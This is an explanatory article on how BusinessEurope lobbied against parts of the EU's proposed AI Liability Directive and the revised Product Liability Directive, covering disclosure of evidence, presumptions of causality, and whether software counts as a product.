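# BusinessEurope on the EU's AI Liability Directive proposal and the revised Product Liability Directive

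## BusinessEurope and EU liability law before the 2022 proposals

BusinessEurope is a Brussels-based federation of national employers' and industry associations that represents companies before the European Union. From 2017 onwards it argued with the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, over who should pay when software or artificial intelligence causes damage, and especially over what an injured person should have to prove. The dispute intensified when the Commission proposed two directives in September 2022. Directives are EU laws that each member state must write into its national law. The directive on AI liability never became law, but the one replacing the EU's 1985 rules on defective products passed in 2024.

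In its position paper *Product Liability and AI Liability Directives* (14 April 2023), BusinessEurope said it represented 40 national associations and called itself a "Social Partner", the EU's term for an employers' or workers' organisation that the Commission must consult before proposing social legislation. Liability law falls outside that procedure, and in this area BusinessEurope works much as other lobby groups do. It has an entry in the EU's transparency register, replies to public consultations, signs joint statements with other associations and sends lawmakers position papers, some with draft amendments. In *Product Liability Directive* (October 2023), it described itself as "the leading advocate for growth and competitiveness at European level".

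### Liability and proof

Suppose a tumble dryer catches fire and burns a kitchen, and the owner wants the manufacturer to pay. Under fault-based liability, she must show that the manufacturer breached a duty, for instance by skipping a thermostat test that a careful firm would have run, and that this breach caused the fire. Under strict liability, she must show that the dryer was defective, that the kitchen burned and that the defect caused the fire. If she does, the manufacturer must pay even if it took every care.

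Either way, she carries the burden of proof. If the fire has destroyed the thermostat and the experts cannot agree whether the dryer or the wall socket started it, she loses, even if it was the dryer. Lawmakers can ease this burden in two ways. They can create a rebuttable presumption, so that once she shows, for example, that the dryer did not meet a mandatory safety requirement, the court presumes it was defective unless the manufacturer disproves it. They can also let courts order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds, such as test reports and complaints from other owners.

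If software controls the heat, the mistake may lie in the code that came with the machine, an update two years later, another firm's app or the data from a sensor, and the logs that would identify the cause may be on a server the owner has never heard of. A machine-learning model adds to the difficulty because its developers may be unable to reconstruct why it chose a certain temperature on a certain night, and if it keeps learning after the sale, it may no longer behave as it did when it left the factory. It is also less clear what counts as a defect. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) points out that makers build advanced robots to act autonomously, so one could argue that not every unforeseen action is a defect. A claimant who has to prove fault must also find a human breach of duty and trace it through the model to the harmful output.

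BusinessEurope has not denied any of this. In 2023 it accepted that the "black box" character of AI may make it hard to assign liability, but it objected to introducing new rules before anyone had proved they were needed.

### The 1985 directive and the dispute over software

The 1985 Product Liability Directive (85/374/EEC) introduced strict liability for defective products across what is now the EU. The Commission thought at the time that any other type of liability would leave injured people with "almost insurmountable difficulties of proof", or might miss the most important causes of damage.

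Under the directive, an injured person did not have to prove fault, but Article 4 still required proof of the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. A product was defective if it lacked the safety that a person is entitled to expect, given its presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time when the producer put it into circulation. Defectiveness did not depend on how well the product worked or whether a better model came out later. Compensation covered death, personal injury and damage above €500 to other property meant for private use. Claimants had three years to sue, and their rights expired ten years after the product entered circulation.

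A producer could still escape liability by proving one of the listed defences. The most contested was the development risk defence, which protects a producer if the science at the time could not have revealed the defect. Five member states (Finland, France, Hungary, Luxembourg and Spain) had withdrawn it, some only for certain products such as medicines.

Over the years, the EU's Court of Justice made the claimant's task somewhat easier. It held that a court may treat a device such as a pacemaker as defective, without examining it, if it belongs to a production series with a potential defect. It allowed national law to give consumers a right to information from a manufacturer about a product's adverse effects. In a 2017 judgment, *Sanofi Pasteur*, it accepted national rules that let a judge find a defect and a causal link from "serious, specific and consistent" evidence even where the science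 is inconclusive, provided that the burden of proof is not reversed. So by 2022 European product liability law already had room for inferences in the claimant's favour and for access to a producer's information, but there was no common EU rule on either.

It was unclear whether software counted as a "product" at all. Article 2 defined a product as any movable, and included electricity. Many lawyers read this as covering only tangible goods, and there was little else on the market in 1985. By the time of the evaluation, legal writers openly disagreed about software. Some held that it usually takes the form of a movable item, and others that it is closer to a service. Embedded software was the easier case, because the producer is liable for the whole finished product, including the code in it when it goes on sale. That reasoning did not extend to stand-alone software or anything a user installed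 later.

National law filled the gap in only some member states. According to the European Commission, 18 had no rules on liability outside contract specifically for damage from defective services or intangibles such as software. The other nine had some form of such liability, mostly through general tort law, and Greece and Lithuania extended the directive's rules to these cases.

### The 2017 consultation and the 2018 evaluation

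The Commission began its first full evaluation of the directive in 2016 and opened a public consultation in January 2017. BusinessEurope replied on the closing day, 26 April 2017, with *Liability for defective products* (2017). (Its 2023 paper misdates this reply to 2016.) The reply said that the directive struck a good balance between consumers and producers, and that its broad principles could cover smart devices, the Internet of Things and the cloud. For technology that works more like a service, such as software used online, BusinessEurope thought the existing legal framework should be enough, though its key messages did not specify which part. It made an exception only for completely autonomous systems such as self-driving cars, for which special rules "might" be appropriate after an in-depth analysis. It also resisted two ideas then under discussion at the Commission. It argued that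 contracts between companies should determine liability, rather than a rule placing it on whichever firm is best placed to avoid a risk, and that companies should decide for themselves whether to buy insurance, rather than being required to.

Of the 40 producers who answered the same consultation, 26 agreed that providers of software, applications and algorithms should potentially be liable, and four disagreed. The Commission also reported that most of the businesses it consulted already regarded apps and non-embedded software as "products" under the directive. The respondents were few and self-selected, so their answers are weak evidence of the views of European industry as a whole, but they do not suggest that businesses were united on the question.

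The evaluation covered the years 2000 to 2016 and all 28 countries then in the EU. An outside contractor, Technopolis, did most of the fieldwork. The consultation drew 113 online replies and 14 position papers. A telephone survey reached 457 businesses, and the contractor held 61 interviews. A targeted survey of more than 400 people and organisations drew only 26 complete replies. A network of lawyers searched national databases for court cases, but the databases were incomplete. In France, for example, the main ones left out first-instance decisions. The Commission warned that its count of cases was probably too low and not fully representative.

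With that caveat, the lawyers found 798 product liability claims in national courts, of which the injured party won 476, about 60%. Of the failed claims, 32% failed because the claimant could not prove the defect and 21% because the claimant could not prove the causal link. The producer's defences together accounted for only 10% of the failures, and the much-disputed development risk defence for 4%. The Commission put the share of disputes resolved in court at only 32%, compared with 46% through direct negotiation, 15% through mediation, arbitration and similar procedures, and 7% through other routes, such as settlement with an insurer.

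BusinessEurope used these figures in 2023 to argue that the case for easing the burden of proof was weak. In a footnote, it wrote incorrectly that 40% of all cases were dismissed because of problems with evidence. The 40% includes every case that claimants lost, for any reason. The evaluation's chart of failed claims shows 102 lost on defect and 67 on causation, a total of 169, or about 21% of the 798 cases. The error nearly doubles the apparent size of the problem, which weakens BusinessEurope's own argument.

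BusinessEurope said that 60 to 70% of cases end in amicable settlement, which fits the European Commission's numbers, and that no issues of evidence occur in them. The Commission's data do not support the second claim, because settlements were mostly confidential or absent from official databases, so nobody could see how evidence had affected them. The claim is also hard to believe, because what a claimant can get in a settlement depends on what both sides expect a court to do. BusinessEurope also reported the conclusion that the burden of proof does not affect the directive's effectiveness, but the Commission wrote that the burden of proof and the €500 threshold "may create difficulties to an effective application of the Directive". BusinessEurope placed the evidence problem mainly in medicines and medical products, while the Commission's conclusions also mention emerging digital technologies.

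BusinessEurope cited the 60% success rate accurately, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only people who sued. It excludes anyone who gave up because of the price of an expert report, and the Commission thought that for some products the costs of a claim could be very high or even prohibitive for consumers.

The evaluation found little evidence on digital products, so it barely tested either BusinessEurope's view that the directive was fit for the digital age or the view that it had failed. The contractor found one relevant case in 17 years, an unsuccessful Bulgarian claim for about €800 over files lost from a faulty external hard disk. BusinessEurope later wrote that the claimant had failed to prove the defect, but in the Commission's account he could not show that the files had been on the disk before it failed, or what their loss had cost him. A single case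 is weak evidence, though this one did concern proof. The Commission concluded that the directive worked on the whole, that the definition of a product needed clarifying and that it could draw no robust conclusions about new technology without more evidence.

### January 2022 and the two proposals

An expert group on liability and new technologies reported in 2019, and the Commission published a White Paper on AI in 2020. In October 2020, the European Parliament called for liability rules adapted to the digital world. A new public consultation followed, and BusinessEurope published its comments in *Adapting liability rules to the digital age and artificial intelligence* (10 January 2022).

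BusinessEurope again called the 1985 directive future-proof, technology-neutral and flexible. This time it also argued that the directive should remain based on physical products and cover only physical injury and property damage, which would exclude claims for lost data as such. For embedded software, it asked only for clearer guidance. Commission guidance does not bind the courts, so it might not have settled lawyers' disagreement about Article 2. In 2017 BusinessEurope had praised the directive as flexible enough to cover the cloud, but now that there was a real prospect of wider scope, it stressed physical products.

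BusinessEurope did not rule out separate liability rules for AI, but it wrote that the case for them should rest on "solid evidence" and that they should apply only to specific, high-risk uses. It also wanted product liability law to be consistent with the AI Act, the regulation then under negotiation that sorts AI systems by risk. AmCham EU, which speaks for American companies in Europe, had gone further a day earlier. In *Civil liability* (2022), its reply to the same consultation, it argued that liability for AI required neither a change to the old directive nor a new law. BusinessEurope's condition was still demanding. Few courts had yet seen a claim over damage by an opaque AI system, so evidence from decided cases was bound to be scarce even if such systems did pose a real difficulty.

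The Commission presented two proposals on 28 September 2022 without waiting for such cases. The European Commission's *Proposal for a directive on liability for defective products* (2022) aimed to replace the 1985 directive with strict liability rules that treat software and AI systems as products and ease the burden of proof in complex cases. The AI Liability Directive proposal was meant for people suing under national fault-based rules over harm to which an AI system contributed. It would have given them easier access to evidence and, under certain conditions, a lighter burden of proof.

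## The April 2023 objections to disclosure duties and presumptions

In its April 2023 position paper, BusinessEurope objected to Articles 3 and 4 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) on AI liability, and to their counterparts in the product liability proposal, Articles 8 and 9. Article 3 dealt with access to evidence and Article 4 with proof of causation. Neither would have created a new right to compensation.

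### How Article 3 worked

Article 3 applied only to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It let a court order evidence from the provider, another company that had taken on the provider's legal duties, or the "user", which in the draft AI Act meant the business or public body operating the system.

The proposal let a "potential claimant" apply for disclosure before suing anyone. She first had to ask the company for the evidence and be refused. She then had to identify a specific high-risk system that she suspected of causing the damage, and give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. Someone who had already sued could also seek evidence from a company outside the case, but only after making all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant.

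The court could order only as much disclosure as was necessary and proportionate. The recitals, which precede the articles of an EU law and explain them, give the example of handing over only those parts of a data set that would prove a breach of the AI Act. Judges had to take trade secrets and other confidential information into account, and could protect a trade secret by limiting who saw the documents or attended the hearing. The company also had to be able to challenge the order.

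A company that turned down the initial request faced no penalty. But if a defendant in a damages claim disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The defendant could rebut this presumption with other evidence.

Article 8 of the product liability proposal covered every kind of product, but only people already claiming compensation could use it, and only against the defendant.

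### Fishing expeditions, rivals and trade secrets

BusinessEurope called Article 8 "entirely unacceptable" for lack of safeguards and had broadly the same concerns about Article 3. It warned of "fishing expeditions", in which a party demands large amounts of material in the hope of finding something to sue over, and of "US style discovery rules". The comparison with US discovery is exaggerated. In American civil cases the parties can demand a wide range of documents from each other, mostly without asking a judge first, while both European proposals required a plausible claim, proportionate disclosure and a judge's approval of each order.

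BusinessEurope's amendment to Article 8 was more moderate than its rhetoric. The Commission wanted claimants to show that their claim was plausible. The amendment would also have required them to show that the evidence was relevant, and would have limited orders to "specific" documents "readily" at the defendant's disposal. It defined documents broadly enough to include emails and computer files, and it kept the paragraphs on proportionality and trade secrets. The main difficulty is the word "specific", because outsiders often do not know which documents a company has.

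BusinessEurope also complained that nothing in Article 8 would stop a claimant from obtaining evidence and then dropping the case. That is true, but allowing this was partly the purpose of disclosure under the AI proposal, because the European Commission wanted people to find out early if they had no case or had suspected the wrong company. BusinessEurope's objection about confidentiality was stronger. The AI proposal let courts take special protective measures only for trade secrets. Courts had to weigh other confidential information before ordering disclosure, but the proposal did not provide for protecting it afterwards. It also set no timetable or format for disclosure, both of which BusinessEurope asked for.

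BusinessEurope also worried that competitors might pose as "potential claimants" to get valuable information. The definition covered companies as well as individuals, but a rival would have had to produce evidence of a plausible claim for damage by a particular system, which is hard for a company that the system has never harmed. BusinessEurope wanted to restrict disclosure to people who had already sued or, failing that, to require potential claimants to show a connection with the system or its developer. Restricting disclosure in this way would have forced people to sue before they knew whom to sue, even though many companies may have contributed to a high-risk system. Requiring a connection would have added little to the plausibility test.

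BusinessEurope also proposed limiting "relevant evidence" to the documentation, information and logs that the AI Act or certain other EU product laws require. Companies would then have known in advance what they might have to hand over, and the limit fits the Commission's reasoning, which tied disclosure to the Act's record-keeping duties. But it would also have excluded some of the most useful evidence. For example, a claimant could not have used Article 3 to get an email in which an engineer warned a manager that a system was failing, if no law required the company to keep it.

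Finally, BusinessEurope wanted companies to be able to refuse disclosure on "reasonable grounds", both before and during a case, without the refusal counting against them. The proposal already allowed this before a case. For that reason, the *Position Paper on AI Liability* (2022) by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, criticised the initial request as a formality that would only prolong the procedure. During a case, BusinessEurope's change would have removed the directive's main incentive to obey a court order. Courts would have had to rely on their national means of enforcement, which the European Commission thought could cause delay and extra expense.

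Some objections were practical. BusinessEurope pointed out that Belgium has no discovery or pre-trial disclosure procedure, so its courts probably lacked the means to handle confidential evidence in this way. Eurochambres, the European association of chambers of commerce, also raised concerns about the effect on national civil procedure in its position paper, *European Commission's proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive (AILD)* (2023), although it welcomed some harmonisation.

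### Litigation funders and the cost to small firms

BusinessEurope argued that disclosure would encourage third-party litigation funding, in which an outside investor pays for a lawsuit in return for a share of the award. It feared that funders, "historically" from outside the EU, would bundle consumer claims together and use the new rules to pressure companies. It wanted funders to operate openly and meet future EU requirements. It also wanted product liability claims to be subject to the safeguards in the EU's 2020 directive on representative actions, which are lawsuits that approved bodies bring on behalf of many consumers.

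Article 6 of the AI proposal would have brought claims under the new law within the 2020 directive, so those safeguards would have covered representative actions over AI. But they might not have covered every funded claim, because Article 2 would also have let anyone who had acquired an injured person's rights by contract sue, which could include a company that buys up claims. BusinessEurope did not mention this provision, although it would have supported its case better than a general warning about foreign funders. It also gave no figures for how many funded claims there were or how many were abusive.

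BusinessEurope also argued that disclosure would be expensive for small firms, a third of which had no liability insurance, according to the 2018 evaluation. It added that for high-risk systems, complying with the AI Act could cost roughly 17% of AI investment, and conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules before it goes on sale, another 13.5%.

Both percentages come from research for the Commission. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that meeting the planned requirements for an example AI system that costs €170,000 to develop would cost €29,277 a year, or 17.22% of the development cost. After allowing for what companies would do anyway and for learning over time, they put the cost in 2025 at €18,629, or 11%. The 13.5% is the €23,000 cost of having an outside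 body certify one system, which falls to €16,800 if the product already has to go through a similar check. These estimates could also be too low, because they assume a wage of €32 an hour, which most experts at a workshop considered unrealistic for AI specialists.

CEPS, which led the study, objected after another think tank applied the 17% to all AI spending in Europe. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the main costs apply only to high-risk systems, and that the full 17% applies only to companies that do not yet meet any of the requirements. A year and a half later, BusinessEurope stated the first point correctly but left out the second.

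More importantly, these are costs of the AI Act, which companies would have to pay with or without a liability directive. The item closest to disclosure is documentation and record-keeping, which Renda and colleagues put at €4,390 per system. None of the figures measures the cost of finding documents for a court, and this should be easier for a firm that already keeps the records.

### The presumption of causality in Article 4

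Article 4 was about the link between a person's fault and what the AI system then did. Suppose a farm uses an AI system to control an irrigation pump. The manual requires weekly cleaning of the soil sensor, but the farm has not cleaned it for two months. One night the pump runs until morning and floods the cellar next door. The system also uses weather forecasts, electricity prices and its own past results, and nobody can reconstruct why it left the pump on.

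Under the Commission's text, the neighbour had to meet three conditions:

- She had to prove fault, meaning that the farm had breached a duty of care "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". If national law requires anyone who pumps water to take care not to flood the neighbours, the neglected sensor could be such a breach. (A court could also presume fault if the defendant had disobeyed a disclosure order, but Article 3 did not apply here because irrigation software like this is not high-risk.)
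- It had to be reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output. A dirty sensor that wrongly reports dry soil is a likely reason for a pump to keep running.
- She had to prove that the output, in this case the command to keep pumping, had caused the flood.

Because the system was not high-risk, the court also had to find that it would be excessively difficult for her to prove the link between the dirty sensor and the pumping. The court would probably find this and then presume the link. The farm would have to rebut that presumption, for example with readings showing that the sensor worked normally that night.

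For high-risk systems, the claimant did not have to show that proving the causal link was excessively difficult, but the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove it. BusinessEurope welcomed this exception. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on certain breaches of the AI Act: poor training data, too little transparency or human oversight, inadequate accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, or failure to correct or recall a faulty system. Against a professional user, she could rely on a failure to follow the instructions or monitor the system, or on the use of irrelevant input data. People who used AI privately were mostly exempt from the presumption. The European Commission also left out cases where the AI only gave advice and a person made the decision, because causation is no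 harder to prove there than usual.

BusinessEurope wanted the presumption to apply only to high-risk systems, and only if the breach of the AI Act was relevant to the damage. Under its version, the neighbour would get no presumption. She could prove that the farm had neglected the sensor and that the pump had flooded her cellar, but she would also have to prove, to the standard her national courts require, that the neglect had caused the system to keep pumping. If nobody can explain why the system kept pumping, she may well lose.

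BusinessEurope reasoned that only about 5 to 15% of AI systems are high-risk and that the rest have few obligations under the AI Act. But fault under Article 4 of the proposed AI Liability Directive could be a breach of either the AI Act or an ordinary national duty of care. The Act classifies systems mainly by their use, so a low-risk system can be just as hard to explain as a high-risk one.

The restriction also undercut BusinessEurope's case for limiting strict product liability for AI to high-risk systems, which rested partly on the expectation that the AI Liability Directive would ease the burden of proof for all AI systems. If lawmakers had granted both requests, people harmed by AI systems that were not high-risk could have relied on neither strict liability nor the presumption.

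The proposal already mostly required the breach to be relevant. The first condition excluded duties that were not meant to prevent the damage in question, and the second excluded faults that were unlikely to have influenced the output. The European Commission gave the example that a provider's failure to file documents with an authority would not trigger the presumption in a claim for physical injury. However, for users of high-risk systems, the text could be read to mean that breaching any listed duty met the first condition, whatever the duty's purpose. The second condition would still have applied.

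BusinessEurope also proposed new wording for Article 4(1), but the wording made neither change. It appears to replace the Commission's presumed link between the fault and the AI system's output with one between the fault and the "damage alleged in the claim for damages". Read literally, this would have widened the presumption, but it would have made little practical difference because the claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

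### "Guilty until proven innocent"

BusinessEurope said the rules on proof in both proposals amounted to "guilty until proven innocent". It called Article 4 a "de facto reversal" of the burden of proof, which would force a defendant to "prove a negative". The European Commission denied reversing the burden. It said it had chosen rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist" tool and had avoided a reversal because the added liability risk might hamper innovation.

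"Guilty until proven innocent" is an inaccurate description of Article 4. The claimant had to prove the defendant's fault before the presumption could help her, unless the defendant had disobeyed a court order to disclose evidence. She also had to prove that the AI system's output had caused the damage. Once the conditions were met, however, the defendant had to disprove the link between the fault and the output. The Commission's own example of a rebuttal was to show that the fault could not have caused the damage, which may be very hard if the developers cannot explain the system either. The underlying disagreement was over who should bear the loss when nobody can explain what an AI system did. The Commission would have placed it on the party that had broken a rule, provided the breach was a likely cause, while BusinessEurope would have left it with the injured person except in cases involving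 high-risk systems.

BusinessEurope had a stronger argument when it complained that Article 4 did not specify who had to show that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. vzbv also found it unclear how anyone would prove this, and feared that consumers would need expert reports they could not afford.

Article 9 of the product liability proposal let courts presume a defect if a product broke mandatory safety requirements or had an "obvious malfunction". Courts could also presume defect, causation or both if technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. BusinessEurope asked for a clear legal test for "obvious malfunction", which was reasonable, since the result of a case could depend on it. For complex products it wanted further limits, such as severe damage and particularly high safety expectations. A severity limit would not have solved the problem of proof,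 because a small loss can be just as hard to prove as a large one and is less likely to justify the price of an expert. BusinessEurope also claimed that the presumption of defect would in practice require manufacturers to withdraw all products of the same type. But a presumption in a civil case affects only whether the manufacturer owes that claimant compensation. It does not require a recall, although a company that lost might decide on one.

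To support its demand for evidence of a need, BusinessEurope quoted the Commission's impact assessment, which acknowledged that the problem had not yet appeared in any court cases. BusinessEurope concluded that the concern was "theoretical". According to the same passage, there were no cases because most of the AI systems in question were not yet on the market. BusinessEurope applied its standard inconsistently, since it accepted the impact assessment's warning that national laws on AI liability might diverge, which was also a prediction.

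The European Commission's other evidence was mostly opinion and forecast. In a 2020 survey it cited, 43% of companies planning to adopt AI named liability as an external obstacle, more than any other such obstacle. Its consultation drew 233 replies, and most of those who answered confirmed problems with the burden of proof. Businesses preferred easing that burden to strict liability, and small firms were especially in favour of easing it. This complicates BusinessEurope's appeal to the interests of small firms, which could also have used the new rules as claimants.

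Consumer groups thought the Commission's proposal did too little. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *EU liability rules to be modernised but contain AI services blind spot* (2022), published the same day as the proposal, criticised it for making people harmed by AI services prove the operator's fault. vzbv thought that would be "almost impossible" in practice. It pointed out that a rejected job applicant may not know that an AI system was involved, let alone that it was high-risk. vzbv wanted strict liability, especially for high-risk uses, with compulsory insurance. If strict liability had covered the irrigation pump, the neighbour would not have had to prove anything about the sensor. vzbv had no court cases to show how claimants would fare under Article 4 either, but the proposal plainly contained the steps it objected to.

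The legal scholar Philipp Hacker, in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2022), called the package "half-hearted". He thought it was a step in the right direction, but that it would base AI liability mainly on disclosure of evidence and a set of narrow presumptions. His description matches the text more closely than "guilty until proven innocent".

### What BusinessEurope supported

BusinessEurope supported fault-based liability for AI in principle, because companies operating the same system across the single market should not face different risks in different countries. It did not ask the EU to drop the AI Liability Directive, and it called the proposal's attempt to lighten the burden of proof for AI users "positive", as long as producers had protection against arbitrary claims. It also backed a staged approach, with a first review after three years instead of the Commission's five.

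The Commission had proposed minimum harmonisation, which would let countries keep or introduce rules more favourable to claimants, including a true reversal of the burden of proof or strict liability. BusinessEurope asked lawmakers to remove that freedom and adopt full harmonisation, which would prevent countries from departing from the common rules. Combined with its narrower presumption, this would have tightly limited how far national law could help claimants. vzbv also disliked having different rules in each country and would have preferred a high common standard, but it chose minimum harmonisation because it thought the proposed standard was too low.

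BusinessEurope's last condition was that the AI Act be finished first. The liability proposal took its definitions of an AI system, a high-risk system, a provider and a user from the Act, which was still under negotiation in April 2023. BusinessEurope called it "irresponsible" to legislate without settled definitions. This was one of its strongest arguments, because a change to the Act's list of high-risk systems would also have changed who could obtain evidence under Article 3. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, while the AI Liability Directive was still a proposal.

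## Software and the revised Product Liability Directive, 2023 to 2026

The Commission's product liability proposal ended uncertainty about software by adding it to the definition of a product. The definition covered software however it was supplied, whether with a machine, as a phone app or as a cloud service, and it included AI systems. Developers became "manufacturers", subject to strict liability. The Commission excluded source code, which it regarded as pure information, and free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

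The proposal also did not cover digital services themselves, except for a "related service", meaning a digital service without which a product cannot perform one of its functions. The Commission's example was the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system. If a tumble dryer relied on an online service to set the heat, that service would count as a component of the dryer, provided it was within the manufacturer's control. The draft defined control loosely, so recommending another company's service or otherwise influencing its supply was enough.

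### BusinessEurope's case for a narrower scope

In April 2023 BusinessEurope asked lawmakers to limit the revised directive to tangible products and the software embedded in them. This would have kept developers of stand-alone software and providers of software as a service (software used over the internet) outside strict liability. BusinessEurope wanted strict liability for AI only where the AI Act classed the system as high-risk.

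BusinessEurope's limit on AI could have left people with less protection than they had under the 1985 directive, which already made the producer of a robot mower liable for the whole machine, including its code. Read literally, the wording would have ended strict liability for a fault in the mower's AI unless that AI was high-risk. The high-risk category is also a poor guide to the damage that product liability covers. For example, it includes software that screens job applicants. The most likely harm from such software is discrimination, for which the proposal provided no compensation.

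BusinessEurope wanted to leave out stand-alone software mainly because it saw no legal gap to fill. It said people could already rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), on sectoral laws such as the Medical Devices Regulation, or on national tort law. These are weak substitutes for strict liability. The GDPR covers damage from unlawful processing of personal data, so it would not help someone whose insulin app recommended the wrong dose because of a programming error. EU product safety laws set requirements for products but, as the European Commission pointed out, contain no specific liability rules. A claim under national tort law usually requires proof of fault.

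BusinessEurope also argued that a single rule for all software ignored differences in risk and in how much control developers have. A calendar app is less dangerous than software that runs a boiler, but strict liability already reflects this to some extent, because a developer pays only if a defect causes damage that the law covers, and a calendar app will rarely do that. The point about control has some merit for a small firm whose code ends up in a machine that another company designed, but much less for a software-as-a-service provider, which runs the program itself and can correct it at any time.

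BusinessEurope also based an argument on *Krone*, a 2021 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. BusinessEurope inferred that pure information is not a product, which the Commission accepted. BusinessEurope also inferred that the directive should not cover a digital service if it does not cover the same service in non-digital form.

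That second inference goes further than the case. Software can cause damage simply by running, for example by overheating a dryer, whereas a newspaper tip harms nobody until a reader follows it. An app that only gives advice is harder to distinguish from the newspaper tip, because it too depends on a person acting on what it displays. The Court was also interpreting the 1985 directive, which lawmakers were free to replace.

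BusinessEurope also wanted consistency with the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the cybersecurity of digital products that was then under negotiation. It pointed out that the draft Act sorted these products into four risk classes and did not cover software as a service. Matching definitions would have simplified compliance, but the two laws could have different scopes without contradicting each other because the Act dealt with product security and not compensation.

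BusinessEurope pointed out in a footnote that when someone downloads software directly from a company outside Europe, there is usually no importer to sue. This could make some claims hard to enforce, but it is a poor reason to rule out claims against developers whom European courts can reach.

### Why the Commission covered all software

The European Commission had considered a scope close to the one BusinessEurope wanted. Its option 1a would have covered software and digital services that a product needs to work, but not stand-alone software. The Commission preferred option 1b, which added programs that can cause harm by themselves, such as a medical app on a smartphone, and software that another company adds to a product later. Option 1c would also have compensated people for discrimination and breaches of privacy, which the Commission thought other laws should handle.

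The Commission wanted people to have the same protection whether the defect that harmed them was physical or digital. It also expected clear liability to encourage developers to sell only safe software. BusinessEurope's dividing line would have produced odd results. A dryer's owner could have claimed under strict liability if a faulty heating program came installed in the machine, but she might have had to prove fault if she had downloaded the same program from an independent developer.

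Most respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted it to clarify that software is a product, although most industry respondents preferred non-binding guidelines, as BusinessEurope had in 2022. All groups broadly agreed that a cybersecurity weakness could make a product defective. BusinessEurope nevertheless asked lawmakers to leave cybersecurity requirements out of the test for a defect. It argued that consumers could sue the maker of the physical product, which could then recover the cost from its suppliers under their contracts. That would not help anyone harmed by stand-alone software, because there would be no maker of a physical product to sue.

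The Commission expected option 1b to raise compensation by €0.15 million to €22.13 million a year and producers' insurance premiums by €4.35 million to €8.69 million. The compensation estimate is very uncertain, since the top of the range is almost 150 times the bottom. Even the highest figures are small for the whole EU, and BusinessEurope offered no estimate of its own to support its warning that strict liability would hold back European AI developers.

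### Data, psychological harm and learning systems

BusinessEurope wanted compensation to cover only material losses, which for lost data meant costs such as restoring a backup or retyping the information. It feared "limitless litigation" over software bugs. It also asked what would count as medically recognised psychological harm, and whether a psychiatrist's bill would be enough to prove it. This was a fair question, because the answer would affect how many people could claim and what evidence they would need.

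BusinessEurope's objection to the rule on learning systems was weaker. The proposal told courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when deciding whether it was defective. BusinessEurope called this a "simple presumption of defectiveness" and wanted to leave the matter to the AI Act and the AI Liability Directive. But the ability to learn was only a factor for courts to weigh, not a presumption, so a claimant would still have had to prove the defect unless a separate presumption applied.

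BusinessEurope supported the exemption for open-source software but wanted it in an article, because the Commission had put it only in a recital. It also asked for at least two years to adapt, instead of one.

### The joint statements of May and October 2023

On 16 May 2023 BusinessEurope and nine other associations issued a joint statement against the proposal. Insurance Europe's *Proposed PLD revision may undermine Europe's competitiveness* (2023) lists the signatories. They included groups for retailers, online shops, insurers, drug companies, medical technology firms and chambers of commerce. The others were Orgalim, which represents technology industries, and the European Justice Forum, which campaigns on civil litigation.

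On software, EuroCommerce's *Proposed Product Liability Directive revision may undermine Europe's competitiveness* (2023) was milder than BusinessEurope's own paper. It called for "more investigation" into the effects of strict liability but did not ask lawmakers to exclude stand-alone programs. It also asked for protection against mass claims and litigation funders, a narrower definition of damage, safeguards on disclosure, tighter presumptions and the restoration of the 1985 directive's financial limits, including the €500 threshold for property damage.

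The signatories argued that without these limits small claims would pile up and insurance would become harder to provide. They accused the Commission of ignoring evidence that the thresholds worked, but cited none. In a footnote to its April paper, however, BusinessEurope wrote that the 2018 evaluation had found that in four out of five cases people did not seek compensation because their loss was below the threshold. Removing the threshold might therefore bring many more claims, as industry feared, but would also help people who previously had no claim under the directive.

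The large internet companies campaigned separately. On 24 May 2023 DOT Europe (2023), whose members included Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, announced a letter in which a separate coalition of associations urged members of the European Parliament not to rush. When two parliamentary committees voted on the text in October, DOT Europe objected specifically to including stand-alone software. Its public position was closer to BusinessEurope's original demand than the joint industry statements were.

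BusinessEurope and its partners issued their second joint statement on 20 October, as negotiators from the Parliament, the Council (which represents national governments) and the Commission prepared to agree a final text. APPLiA, which represents makers of home appliances, and DigitalEurope, which represents digital companies, had joined BusinessEurope and the other nine signatories. On software, the group again asked only for more investigation. It now concentrated on evidence rules and lost data, and supported the Parliament's idea of a minimum claim for lost data.

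The statement also attacked a change the Parliament made to the presumptions. The Commission's draft required a claimant in a complex case to show that a defect was "likely", but the Parliament wanted "possible" to be enough. *Reversal of Burden of Proof*, by the law firm Jones Day, argued that this would have shifted the burden to the producer unless a defect was impossible. The firm was sympathetic to industry, but its concern was reasonable, because almost any product could be defective.

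The signatories also wanted defendants to be able to request evidence from claimants. The final directive gave defendants this right and kept the word "likely". Both results matched what industry wanted, though this does not prove that the statement caused either.

### The December 2023 deal and the adopted text

The Parliament and the Council reached a political deal on the revised directive on 14 December 2023. In a reaction published the same day, BusinessEurope's Director General, Markus Beyrer, complained that the lawmakers "appear to have ignored some issues which are fundamental". He named litigation funding, a "reversed burden of proof" and a lack of safeguards on disclosure, and urged the lawmakers to reconsider. He criticised the "broad scope" of the revision but did not mention stand-alone software. AmCham EU, which had also opposed changing the old directive, was more positive.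 It called the deal an important step and was encouraged by the Council's summary, though it noted that the final text was not yet public.

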